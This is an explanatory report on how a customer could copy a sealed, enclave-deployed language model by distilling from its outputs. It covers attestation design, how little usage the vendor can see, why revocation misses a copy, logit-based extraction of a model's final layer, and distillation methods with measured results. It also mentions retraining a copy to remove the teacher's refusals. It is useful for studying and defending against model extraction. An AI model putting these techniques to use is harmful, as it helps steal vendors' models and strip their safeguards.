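# Copying a sealed AI model by training on its outputs

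## What sealing a model protects and what it leaves exposed

A large language model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Companies that sell closed models therefore tend to keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send prompts over the internet. This excludes some buyers, such as banks and hospitals whose data is not allowed to leave the building. A few vendors now offer these buyers a sealed model. They send the weights in encrypted form to the customer's own hardware. The customer can query the model, but the weights are decrypted only inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change.

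Sealing protects a model's weights but cannot protect its answers, which the customer pays to receive and can use as training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A customer could save the sealed model's outputs without tampering with the enclave and try to build an unprotected model that does much the same work and remains usable after the vendor switches off the original. It is hard to say directly how close such a copy can come, because nearly all the evidence comes from hosted services and laboratory tests.

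### From encrypted file to answer

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how a sealed deployment can work. It includes installation on a customer's premises as one use. The paper presents a reference design, not a product. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. The vendor encrypts the weights before they leave its hands. The key stays in a key service, a guarded system that holds keys and decides who may use them. The encrypted file can then sit on ordinary storage.
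2. The customer's server starts the enclave and loads a program into it. The program is a generic loader with no secrets of its own, because anyone could take it apart and find them. The hardware computes fingerprints of the program and of the software beneath it.
3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that shows a remote party which code the enclave is running. The report also carries a public key that the enclave has just generated.
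4. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprints. If they match the approved program, it encrypts the key to the weights under the enclave's new public key and sends it back. The customer's machine relays this message and cannot open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to extend to those as well, either through GPUs with their own confidential mode or through a guarded link from the main processor.
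6. Prompts go in and answers come out, through the one channel that the enclave has to the outside.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker with complete control of everything outside the enclave, including the host machine and the network. A customer who owns the server room has that control. They also list ways the enclave could fail, including side channels, physical attacks on memory and flaws in the GPU's protections. Those risks are real but separate from the problem of copying a model through its outputs, so the rest of this report assumes that the enclave is secure.

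The paper's list of risks does not include a customer who trains on the answers, because the paper covers only confidentiality during the computation. Distillation leaves that confidentiality intact. The program in the enclave can run correctly and leak nothing, and a customer can still collect enough of its answers to train a student model.

### Gemini on the customer's own server

Google offers the clearest commercial case. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* (GDC stands for Google Distributed Cloud), the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. The Gemini model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves large enough to hold a whole operating system. Google Cloud's technical description specifies a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, set up on site by a Google technician.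 The only model listed there is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now well behind Google's best. This limits what a copier can gain, because a sealed server exposes only the models the vendor chooses to put on it.

The server needs a constant internet connection because Google keeps checking its attestation. If this check fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it succeeds again. The connected product still seems to be at an early stage, since Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* refers to a public preview with one supported region.

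SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google also made Gemini generally available in an air-gapped configuration, with no outside network connection, in August 2025, when the connected version was only entering preview. Cirrascale, a cloud company, markets both versions. Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* reports a 2026 preview of Gemini on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, whose confidential mode keeps prompts encrypted and hidden from the infrastructure's operators.

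An offline machine cannot reach a remote key service, so the last part of key release has to happen on site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one way to do this, which is to run the key service inside the enclave, but they consider it difficult to engineer. It would be easier to protect the key service with software rules alone, but they warn that any host other than the model's owner could then, in principle, decrypt the weights.

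### What the vendor can see

On an ordinary hosted service, the vendor's computers process prompts in plain text. *Security Model*, a page by the Canadian model developer Cohere, lists the parties who could read a customer's data in such a setup, from the infrastructure provider to the service operator. The vendor can therefore keep the text, if its promises to customers allow it, and search it for signs that someone is harvesting answers.

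A connected sealed server sends back much less. Google Cloud publishes a list of the measurements that its on-premises Gemini servers export: successful requests, unique users, tokens per minute, the distribution of input and output lengths, response times, and the load and temperature of each GPU. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. No metric on the list contains the text of a prompt or an answer. Most of the usage figures are labeled only with the name of the model, so they do not separate one user's traffic from another's. Logging is always on, though the documentation does not specify what the log entries contain. Google could tell from figures like these that a server had written a billion tokens in a month, but not whether those tokens were insurance letters or a training set.

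The vendor can't monitor an offline server while it runs. The vendor can only learn about the server's use later, from records that the customer hands over or a technician collects on a visit.

| | Hosted service | Connected sealed server | Offline sealed server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the machine | The vendor or its cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Text of prompts and answers | Open to the vendor | Absent from the exported metrics | Out of the vendor's sight |
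| Volume of use | Known per account | Known in total | Unknown until someone collects records |
| How the vendor ends use | Closes the account | Refuses attestation or the key | Has no remote means |

The vendor's blindness in the second and third columns is deliberate, because customers buy these systems to keep their data from outsiders, including the vendor. Cohere takes this furthest with Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere runs the service on infrastructure dedicated to one customer, but its staff cannot read the prompts or answers because the customer's software encrypts each request to a key that exists only inside the enclave. Cohere can see only metadata: timing, message sizes and which model the customer called. The same protection applies whether the customer is a hospital sending patient records or someone collecting answers to copy the model.

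In principle, a vendor could seal the weights and still read the prompts, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the model and the secrecy of the data as independent features. In practice, reading the prompts would be hard when the model runs on a customer's premises. Their paper argues that every party should be able to audit the enclave's source code and check that the running program matches it. A customer would then find any function that sent prompts to the vendor, so the vendor would have to negotiate for it openly. A monitor inside the enclave that reported only a verdict might be an acceptable compromise.

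### The customer in question

The vendor of a sealed server knows who its customer is, whereas discussions of model copying usually assume a stranger on the internet. The vendor has the customer's name and address and the hardware's identification numbers on file, and has probably sent a technician to the site. The customer obtained its access lawfully and does not tamper with the enclave. The contract may well forbid training other models on the outputs, but the vendor can enforce that clause only if it finds out about a breach, and the table above suggests that it has little information for detecting one.

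This customer also controls everything around the enclave. Its programs query the model over the local network through a standard chat interface. On Google's system, the access keys they use last up to 366 days. The customer can save every answer to disk without it passing through an outside party.

The licence for a sealed model may also allow heavy use at no extra charge. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) advertises on-premises Gemini under one licence per server, or "all you can eat per server", which Dell says lets teams work "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". This is a hardware seller's marketing, and a contract may be more careful, but it shows how the incentives differ from those of a hosted service. On a hosted service, each token costs the copier money, and a sudden rise in spending may draw attention. Under a flat licence, another million tokens cost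 little beyond electricity, and running the server all night looks like normal use.

### Three things "copy" can mean

Copying a model can mean quite different things, and how worried a vendor should be depends on which one is meant. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) drew up the standard distinctions. The paper covers classifiers, models that assign a label to an input, but most of its reasoning requires only that the attacker see inputs and outputs, as the customer of a sealed server does.

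The most literal copy of a model would have the same weights, but for many common kinds of network, queries alone cannot produce one. One widely used type of artificial neuron passes on positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights leading into such a neuron, along with its bias (the constant it adds to its sum), and halving all the weights leading out leaves the network computing exactly the same function. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the output either. A vast number of weight settings therefore give the same answers to every query, so no number of answers can show which setting the vendor owns.

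A more modest aim is fidelity, where the copy gives the same answers as the original, mistakes included. For a classifier $O$ and its copy $\hat{O}$, Jagielski and colleagues measure it as

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)\right],$$

the share of inputs, drawn from some distribution $D$, on which the two agree on the label. At the limit they agree on every possible input. The researchers reached that limit for networks with two layers, given very precise numerical outputs. They also proved that it can be hopeless in the worst case. Some two-layer networks only 30 neurons wide, fed with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, take on the order of $256^{10}$ queries to pin down, or about $10^{24}$. They constructed those networks to be difficult, so the proof is no forecast for a trained language model. For models with billions of weights, though, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on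 Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, conclude that complete recovery of the parameters remains impractical.

The easiest aim is to match the original at the job. Here the measure is

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\hat{O}(x) = y\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The original model $O$ has dropped out of the formula. The copy need not repeat the teacher's mistakes and may even do better than the teacher. Suppose a teacher gets 90 questions out of 100 right, and a student also gets 90 right but stumbles on ten different ones. The two then disagree on a fifth of the questions, which makes the student a mediocre replica. To a customer who wants 90 right answers it is as good as the original.

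This third kind is the one that threatens a vendor of sealed models. A near-equivalent copy is a student that performs about as well as the teacher on the tasks the customer cares about, whatever its weights are. The standard is looser still for language models, because a summary or a piece of code can be right in many different wordings. It also depends on the customer, since an insurer that needs claims letters does not need the copy to match the teacher at chemistry.

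Zhao and colleagues write the procedure down compactly. The copier sends prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the teacher $M$, within a query budget $B$ that caps how many it can send, and stores each prompt with its answer. It then searches for the student $M'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for differing from the teacher. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in this sum except through the answers, which is why encrypting them does not interfere with it. What a vendor can still influence is the budget and the content of the answers.

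### Why revocation does not reach a copy

Much of the appeal of sealing a model is that the vendor can end a customer's use remotely. The vendor may want to do this because the customer has stopped paying or has misused the model, or because a government has ordered it. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the vendor removes the enclave's permission at the key service, so the enclave receives no key the next time it starts. Google's heartbeat is quicker because it also stops a machine that is already running. Neither method works on an offline server, so the vendor would have to rely on an expiry date built into the enclave's program or get the hardware back.

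All of these controls act on the encrypted original, but the student is a separate file of weights on the customer's disks. It runs on any suitable GPU, needs no key and sends no heartbeat. Its owner can duplicate it, sell it or give it to a subsidiary abroad. The owner can also retrain it to remove refusals or other restrictions it learned from the teacher, which the enclave prevented with the original. The copy receives no updates, so it falls behind the vendor's newer models, though this may not matter for years if it is used for routine work.

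In the basic procedure, the customer needs access to the teacher only while collecting its answers. Training the student on the saved answers can begin at any time, even after the vendor becomes suspicious and revokes access. Revocation therefore only limits how many more answers the customer can collect.

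## What a student model learns from each kind of output

The vendor of a sealed model decides what the program in the enclave returns, which might be a single word, a page of working, or a probability for every token the model could have written. The student's training data and the penalty $\mathcal{L}$ that the copier minimizes both depend on this choice.

### Final answers

The least informative output is an answer alone, such as a category for an insurance claim or a letter on a multiple-choice test. The customer stores each input with its answer and trains the student to reproduce the pairs. They don't show how the teacher reached its answer or how close the second-ranked answer was.

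For simple classification, it may hardly matter whether a student sees all of the teacher's scores or only the winning label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, trained image classifiers to copy a teacher that sorts small pictures into 100 categories and gets 64.0% of them right. Students that saw the teacher's score for every category reached between 59.7% and 61.0%, and a student that saw only the winning label could reach 60.5%. A student that sees only the final number of a ten-step problem is at a greater disadvantage, because it has to find the method itself.

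### Full worked answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it turns everything written so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws one. A customer who saves whole answers has a record of those draws, and can train the student to find each of them likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $q$ is the student's probability. This is the cross-entropy on sampled text. Training with this loss is called sequence-level distillation, and *SODA* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to distil a closed model.

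Training on a teacher's worked answers can transfer most of a narrow skill. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by training a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics, which raised its score on the GSM8K test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained a student, starting from the original model, on 2,000 of the teacher's worked answers. It scored 43.0%, a gain 96% as large as the teacher's. This is about as easy as copying gets, since the skill was narrow and the two models shared an architecture and a starting point. A customer copying a sealed commercial model would normally have to start from a different base model.

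A student trained on worked answers practises only in situations that the teacher created. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, and it makes further errors. The problem grows with the length of the answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calls this the method's main drawback and adds that a student may pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. A vendor can also strip the reasoning trace from the answers, which leaves the student with only part of the working.

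### One token against a whole distribution

A saved answer shows which token the teacher drew at each step but not the probabilities behind the draw. Some interfaces return those as well, in the form of log-probabilities. The student can then train to match the whole distribution, by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's probabilities $p$ to its own probabilities $q$ at each position:

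$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens for responding to a claim, and the token sampled from the teacher is "approve". Under either loss, a training step pushes the student's raw score for each token in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. When training uses only the sampled token, the target is 1 for "approve" and 0 for the other two.

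| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the drawn token | Push from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| refer | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| reject | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The divergence here is about 0.30. The full distribution moves all three scores the right way. The single draw pushes "refer" down, although the student already rates it far too low, and pushes "approve" up five times too hard. Over many draws these errors cancel and the average push equals the value in the last column, so training on sampled text gives the same result but takes longer. To estimate the teacher's 0.1 for "reject" with a standard error of 0.01, a copier would need 900 draws from the same prompt.

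A token drawn from three options carries at most 1.6 bits. The three probabilities, given as whole percentages that add up to 100, can take 5,151 combinations, so they carry up to 12.3 bits, nearly eight times as much. Real vocabularies are far larger (Qwen3's has 151,936 tokens), though most of those tokens have almost no chance of being drawn at any given step.

### What withholding the scores achieves

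Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually give only the top few, perhaps 5 or 20. Nie and colleagues worked out how much this leaves open. They asked how far apart two teacher distributions can be while still producing the same visible scores. Their measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the interface returns raw scores for the top $K$ of $V$ tokens, the greatest possible distance is

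$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest visible score and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the visible scores $z$. In the three-token example with $K=1$, each hidden token could be anything from impossible to as likely as "approve", and the formula gives 2/3. If the interface instead returns the true probability, 0.6, the copier knows that exactly 0.4 is missing, and the uncertainty falls to 0.4.

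On the mathematics teacher, $U_K$ averaged 0.908 at $K=20$ and 0.809 at $K=100$. These figures overstate the restriction's usual strength, because many commercial interfaces return true log-probabilities. With true log-probabilities, the hidden share at $K=20$ averaged only 0.176.

Either way, the numbers measure how well a copier can reconstruct a distribution. The researchers got different results when they measured the skill itself.

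| What the copier trained on | GSM8K score | Share of the teacher's added skill |
|---|---|---|
| General text, no teacher outputs | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-K scores on the mathematics questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full distributions on the mathematics questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| Worked answers | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Worked answers and scores | 45.7% | 102.6% |

Plain text beat full distributions by a wide margin here because the copier in the second and third rows was trained on the teacher's predictions only along the text of the questions, without any of the teacher's solutions. This is consistent with the three-token example. A full distribution carries more information than a token at the same position, but the useful positions for mathematics are inside the solution. Once the copier had worked answers, adding scores helped little, and the gap between the last two rows is only modestly larger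 than the variation between training runs.

The pattern depends on the task. With a teacher trained to write short programs, training on top-K scores alone recovered 46% of the added skill and training on full distributions recovered 44%, while training on generated programs again recovered all of it. All of these skill results come from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, copied into a student of the same design, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a large commercial model. The ranking of output types seems more likely to hold, so a vendor that removes log-probabilities from a sealed model but still returns full answers has probably left a copier most of what it needs to reproduce the model's skills.

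A vendor could also keep returning scores but add random noise to them first, as Wang and colleagues' system Caliber does. In their test on multiple-choice questions, training on clean scores from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher raised the accuracy of three smaller students by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With strong noise, the smallest student gained 2.3 points and the other two ended slightly below where they had started. The same noise cut the teacher's own accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%, which an honest customer would not accept. Wang and colleagues intend the noise only for accounts that a vendor already suspects, but a vendor has little basis for suspicion when the server is sealed. Repeating queries can average out fresh noise, though this takes a larger query budget, and fixing the noise for each input blocks exact repeats. The method covers only scored choices and leaves for future work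 free-form text, which is what most customers of a language model buy.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation deals with the problem of unfamiliar situations by letting the student produce them. The student answers a prompt in its own words, mistakes included, and the teacher reports how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens. One round goes like this:

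1. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, keeping its own log-probability for each token.
2. The teacher reads the same text and returns its log-probability for each token. It does not write anything.
3. Each token gets a reward of $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is positive if the teacher liked the token more than the student did.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely, updates the student, and the next round starts from the improved version.

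Maximizing this reward, averaged over the student's own writing, minimizes the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. In the claims example, a student that writes "reject" gets a reward of $\log(0.1/0.4)$, or −1.39, and one that writes "refer" gets +1.10. *Muted Distillation* (2026) points out that the reverse divergence penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher has none, but not for leaving out some of the answers the teacher might give. The student ends up with one good way of answering rather than a blend of several, which is a reasonable compromise for a customer who wants correct claims letters.

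In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model was scored token by token on a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began this mistaken line of thought. The final answer, though wrong, received no penalty because it followed naturally from what came before. A single grade for the whole answer would have marked it wrong without showing where the error began.

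The measured gains from on-policy distillation are large. Alibaba's Qwen team, whose figures Thinking Machines Lab cites, started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70%. By extrapolating a curve, it estimated that further training on saved answers would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing to reach 70%.

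Success also depends on which teacher and student are paired. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the two need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must offer abilities the student did not encounter in training. Different tokenizers, the rules by which models cut text into tokens, used to be another obstacle, but *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method across model families.

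The second step is difficult for the customer of a sealed model, because the interface has to score text that somebody else wrote. OpenAI's interface once did this, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company removed the option. A list of the teacher's most likely tokens is a poor substitute. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that the top-K form of the reverse divergence needs the teacher's scores for the *student's* most likely tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's top 16. Where student and teacher disagree most, those tokens may be missing from the teacher's list.

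The teacher also has to stay available throughout training, so revoking the model halfway would stop the scoring.

### On-policy training from text alone

Since late 2025, researchers have found ways to train a student on its own writing without any scores from the teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states that such a method must extract guidance from the teacher's text and judge what the current student writes. The second requirement rules out training on a fixed set of examples.

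Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced the missing scores with a second model, a discriminator that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It gives each answer a number $D$, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y^{\text{teacher}}) - D(y^{\text{student}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer gets the clearly higher number. The student, meanwhile, uses $D$ as its reward and learns to write answers that the discriminator rates highly. Both models keep training, so the judge adapts as the student improves. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

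The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the prompts came from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the results and gave the teacher 51.7. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 45.8 before this training, 47.5 after ordinary training on the teacher's text, and 48.9 after training with the discriminator. Ordinary training therefore closed less than a third of the gap, while training with the discriminator closed about half. On test questions from other sources, ordinary training sometimes made students worse, but the discriminator still helped.

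In the headline result, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher. This deserves some suspicion because the student had scored 50.0 before any distillation, so the scale barely separates a modest open model from GPT-5-Chat. The researchers also picked the saved version of each student with the highest GPT-4o score. The test gives some evidence about pleasant, competent chat but very little about hard reasoning or long tasks.

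Ye and colleagues' set-up matters more to the vendor of a sealed model than their scores do. They collected one teacher answer per prompt before training, then trained the student against the discriminator without calling the teacher again. A customer who had already collected the answers could do this training after the vendor revoked access. On-policy training therefore no longer requires log-probabilities or a live teacher.

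A customer who still has access could also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts in words or with a number, which any chat model can do. This feedback is much coarser than a score for every token, because each answer gets a single grade. It also requires queries throughout training.

### Records of tool use

When a model works as an agent, it calls tools such as a database search or a program, reads the results and decides what to do next. The customer can save the complete history: the instructions, each call, what came back and the final result. *Muted Distillation* sets up training turn by turn, with the history so far as the input and the model's next response, a thought and whatever follows it, as the output. A customer who has only the text can train the student on the teacher's turns with the same cross-entropy loss as before, excluding the tool results from the loss because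 the teacher did not write them.

A student can learn a lot from records of tool use because they show the teacher's decisions and the consequences, including when it searched, what it did after an error and when it stopped. The records do not show what would have happened after a different call. If the student searches for the wrong policy number, it gets a result that appears nowhere in the saved histories, and every later turn builds on that result.

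On-policy training would help here too, and a sealed model's customer is unusually well placed to try it. The customer owns the databases and programs, which keep working after revocation, so the student can practise on the real tools. But there is little evidence for this kind of copying. The method in *Muted Distillation* relies on the teacher's log-probabilities for the student's tokens, so it suits a developer distilling its own model better than a customer with a text-only interface.

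### What probabilities leak about the model itself

Log-probabilities also reveal information about the weights. The last step of a language model multiplies a hidden vector of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$ to produce one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. If a model has 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, all its score vectors lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions, whatever the prompt. Anyone who collects enough of these vectors can count the dimensions to find $h$, the model's width, and can recover $W$ up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

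Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024, with OpenAI's permission, that this worked on commercial models. For less than $20, they recovered the full final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 in queries for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not attempt it.

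The attack relied on interfaces that returned log-probabilities or let users raise and lower the scores of chosen tokens, and it was about ten times cheaper where users had both. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. A vendor of a sealed model can also leave those features out of the enclave's program, though this would inconvenience customers who use them to constrain the model's output.

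The leak exposes only the final layer, which is far from a full copy of the model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with the dimensions given above, that layer holds about 2% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, because those layers are not linear, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the final layer alone. They left open whether such attacks add to the threat that distillation already poses.

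### What theory says about learning from queries

Theoretical work from 2025 examines whether a model's whole behaviour might have a simple structure like that of its final layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes a large table. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, called a history. Each column pairs a possible continuation, called a future, with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is the model's log-probability for that token, minus the average over the vocabulary. The model has *logit rank* $d$ if every such table has rank at most $d$, so that some $d$ rows are enough to build all the others by adding and scaling.

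The full table is too large to write down, so the researchers sampled parts of it, with up to 10,000 histories and futures, from a range of open models. A low-rank table approximated each part well, and the quality of the approximation followed the same curve as the parts grew. The researchers could also produce a coherent continuation of one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of which were random strings of tokens.

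In a second paper, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, turn this structure into a guarantee. Their algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a set of test futures. It predicts the teacher's behaviour by combining the basis rows, checks the prediction against the teacher, and adds a new test future whenever the two disagree. In a space of $d$ dimensions, it can run into a new direction only about $d$ times at each position before it has seen them all. If the teacher is close enough to rank $d$, the result lies within total variation $\varepsilon$ of the teacher after roughly

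$$N \approx \frac{T^{13}\, d^{4}\, |\Sigma|^{4}}{\varepsilon^{4}}$$

queries, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the length of the text and $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The time it needs is also polynomial, meaning that it grows as a fixed power of these quantities rather than exponentially. The researchers believe this is the first such end-to-end guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models.

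A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. For a text of 100 tokens, $T^{13}$ alone is $10^{26}$. A better analysis could lower this upper bound, but a copier can't use the current one for planning.

Real models also fall far short of the assumption. The theorem needs the error of the rank-$d$ approximation to be below about $d^{-9.5}$, but in OLMo2-1b, the only model that the second paper measured, the error shrank at a rate of about $d^{-0.1}$. At rank 100, ignoring constants, those rates give errors of $10^{-19}$ and 0.6. The practical demonstration was limited to a simplified version of the algorithm, run on an 8-million-parameter model of children's stories. It produced flawed text, such as a sentence about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

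The algorithm needs the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, on prompts it chooses. Whether a similar method can work from sampled text alone is an open problem. The known way to convert samples to scores can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the scores, unless the interface lets users make the sampling as random as they like. Passively collecting text has a further limit, because even models of rank 2 can contain patterns that experts believe no efficient method can learn from samples.

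That result concerns worst cases, so ordinary distillation can still work. The students in the experiments above started as trained language models, so they had most of the structure before they saw any of the teacher's answers. The theorem is also about faithfully replicating the teacher's distribution, which a customer who wants a near-equivalent copy does not need. Nie and colleagues' best text-only student recovered 96% of the added mathematical skill while its probabilities on general text remained well away from the teacher's.

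## How much data, computing and prior training a copy needs

A student model with the same starting point as its teacher can learn school mathematics from 2,000 worked answers, but copying a commercial model is usually harder for a customer. Researchers have attempted more ambitious copies with training sets of a few hundred to more than a million examples. In their experiments, the student's ability before training predicts the result better than the size of the training set does, so a student's final score is hard to interpret without its score before training.

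Gap closure is a fairer measure. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before training}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before training}}.$$

A ratio of zero means training did not improve the student, and 100% means the student matched the teacher. The ratio can exceed 100% because a student sometimes outperforms its teacher. It becomes unstable when the untrained student already performs almost as well as the teacher.

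### The imitation debate of 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers and said they had nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered tens of thousands of public ChatGPT conversations and answers, up to 150 million tokens in all, and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them.

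Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written which answer rated about 70% of the student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. The clearest figures come from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, with Meta's LLaMA 13B as the student.

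| What LLaMA 13B trained on | Score | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 20 | 0% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 | −45% |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 27 | 64% |
| (ChatGPT itself) | 31 | |

The broad students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the student 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate at which two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt match in this respect. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge saw confident, well-organized text and missed its errors.

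Gudibande and colleagues explained this by noting that a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from an enormous body of text. The imitation data was around a thousand times smaller than that text. They concluded that a broad copy would take either a vast collection of outputs or a better base model, and that companies with a large lead had little to fear from imitation. They acknowledged that they had used only simple methods. Their emphasis on the base model has held up well, but their reassurance to companies has not, at least for mathematics and code.

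### What reasoning traces changed

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were usually short. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write a long reasoning trace before answering, in which they try approaches and correct themselves. A student model trained on these traces can learn a way of solving problems as well as a style of writing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the first large demonstration of this method. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 samples and trained six public models on them, with no reinforcement learning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and a 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained the student's base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, it scored only 47.0%. DeepSeek owned R1 and had its full reasoning traces, which a sealed model might not return.

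Far smaller training sets also worked. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. The Qwen model solved 8 AIME problems before training and 15 after, while Gemini solved 18. When the researchers made the trained model continue reasoning each time it was about to stop, it solved 17.

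Muennighoff and colleagues also list AIME 2024 scores for other students built on Qwen2.5 models of the same size, which allows a rough comparison.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Student's score | Teacher's score | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, no extra thinking time | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 71% |
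| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% | 69% |
| DeepSeek's own 32B student | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% | 86% |

The last column uses 26.7%, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's score, as every student's starting point, which is only approximately right for DeepSeek's student. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences among the first three rows aren't meaningful. Comparing the two R1 students is more useful because they had the same teacher. The second had 47 times as much data and scored 9 points higher.

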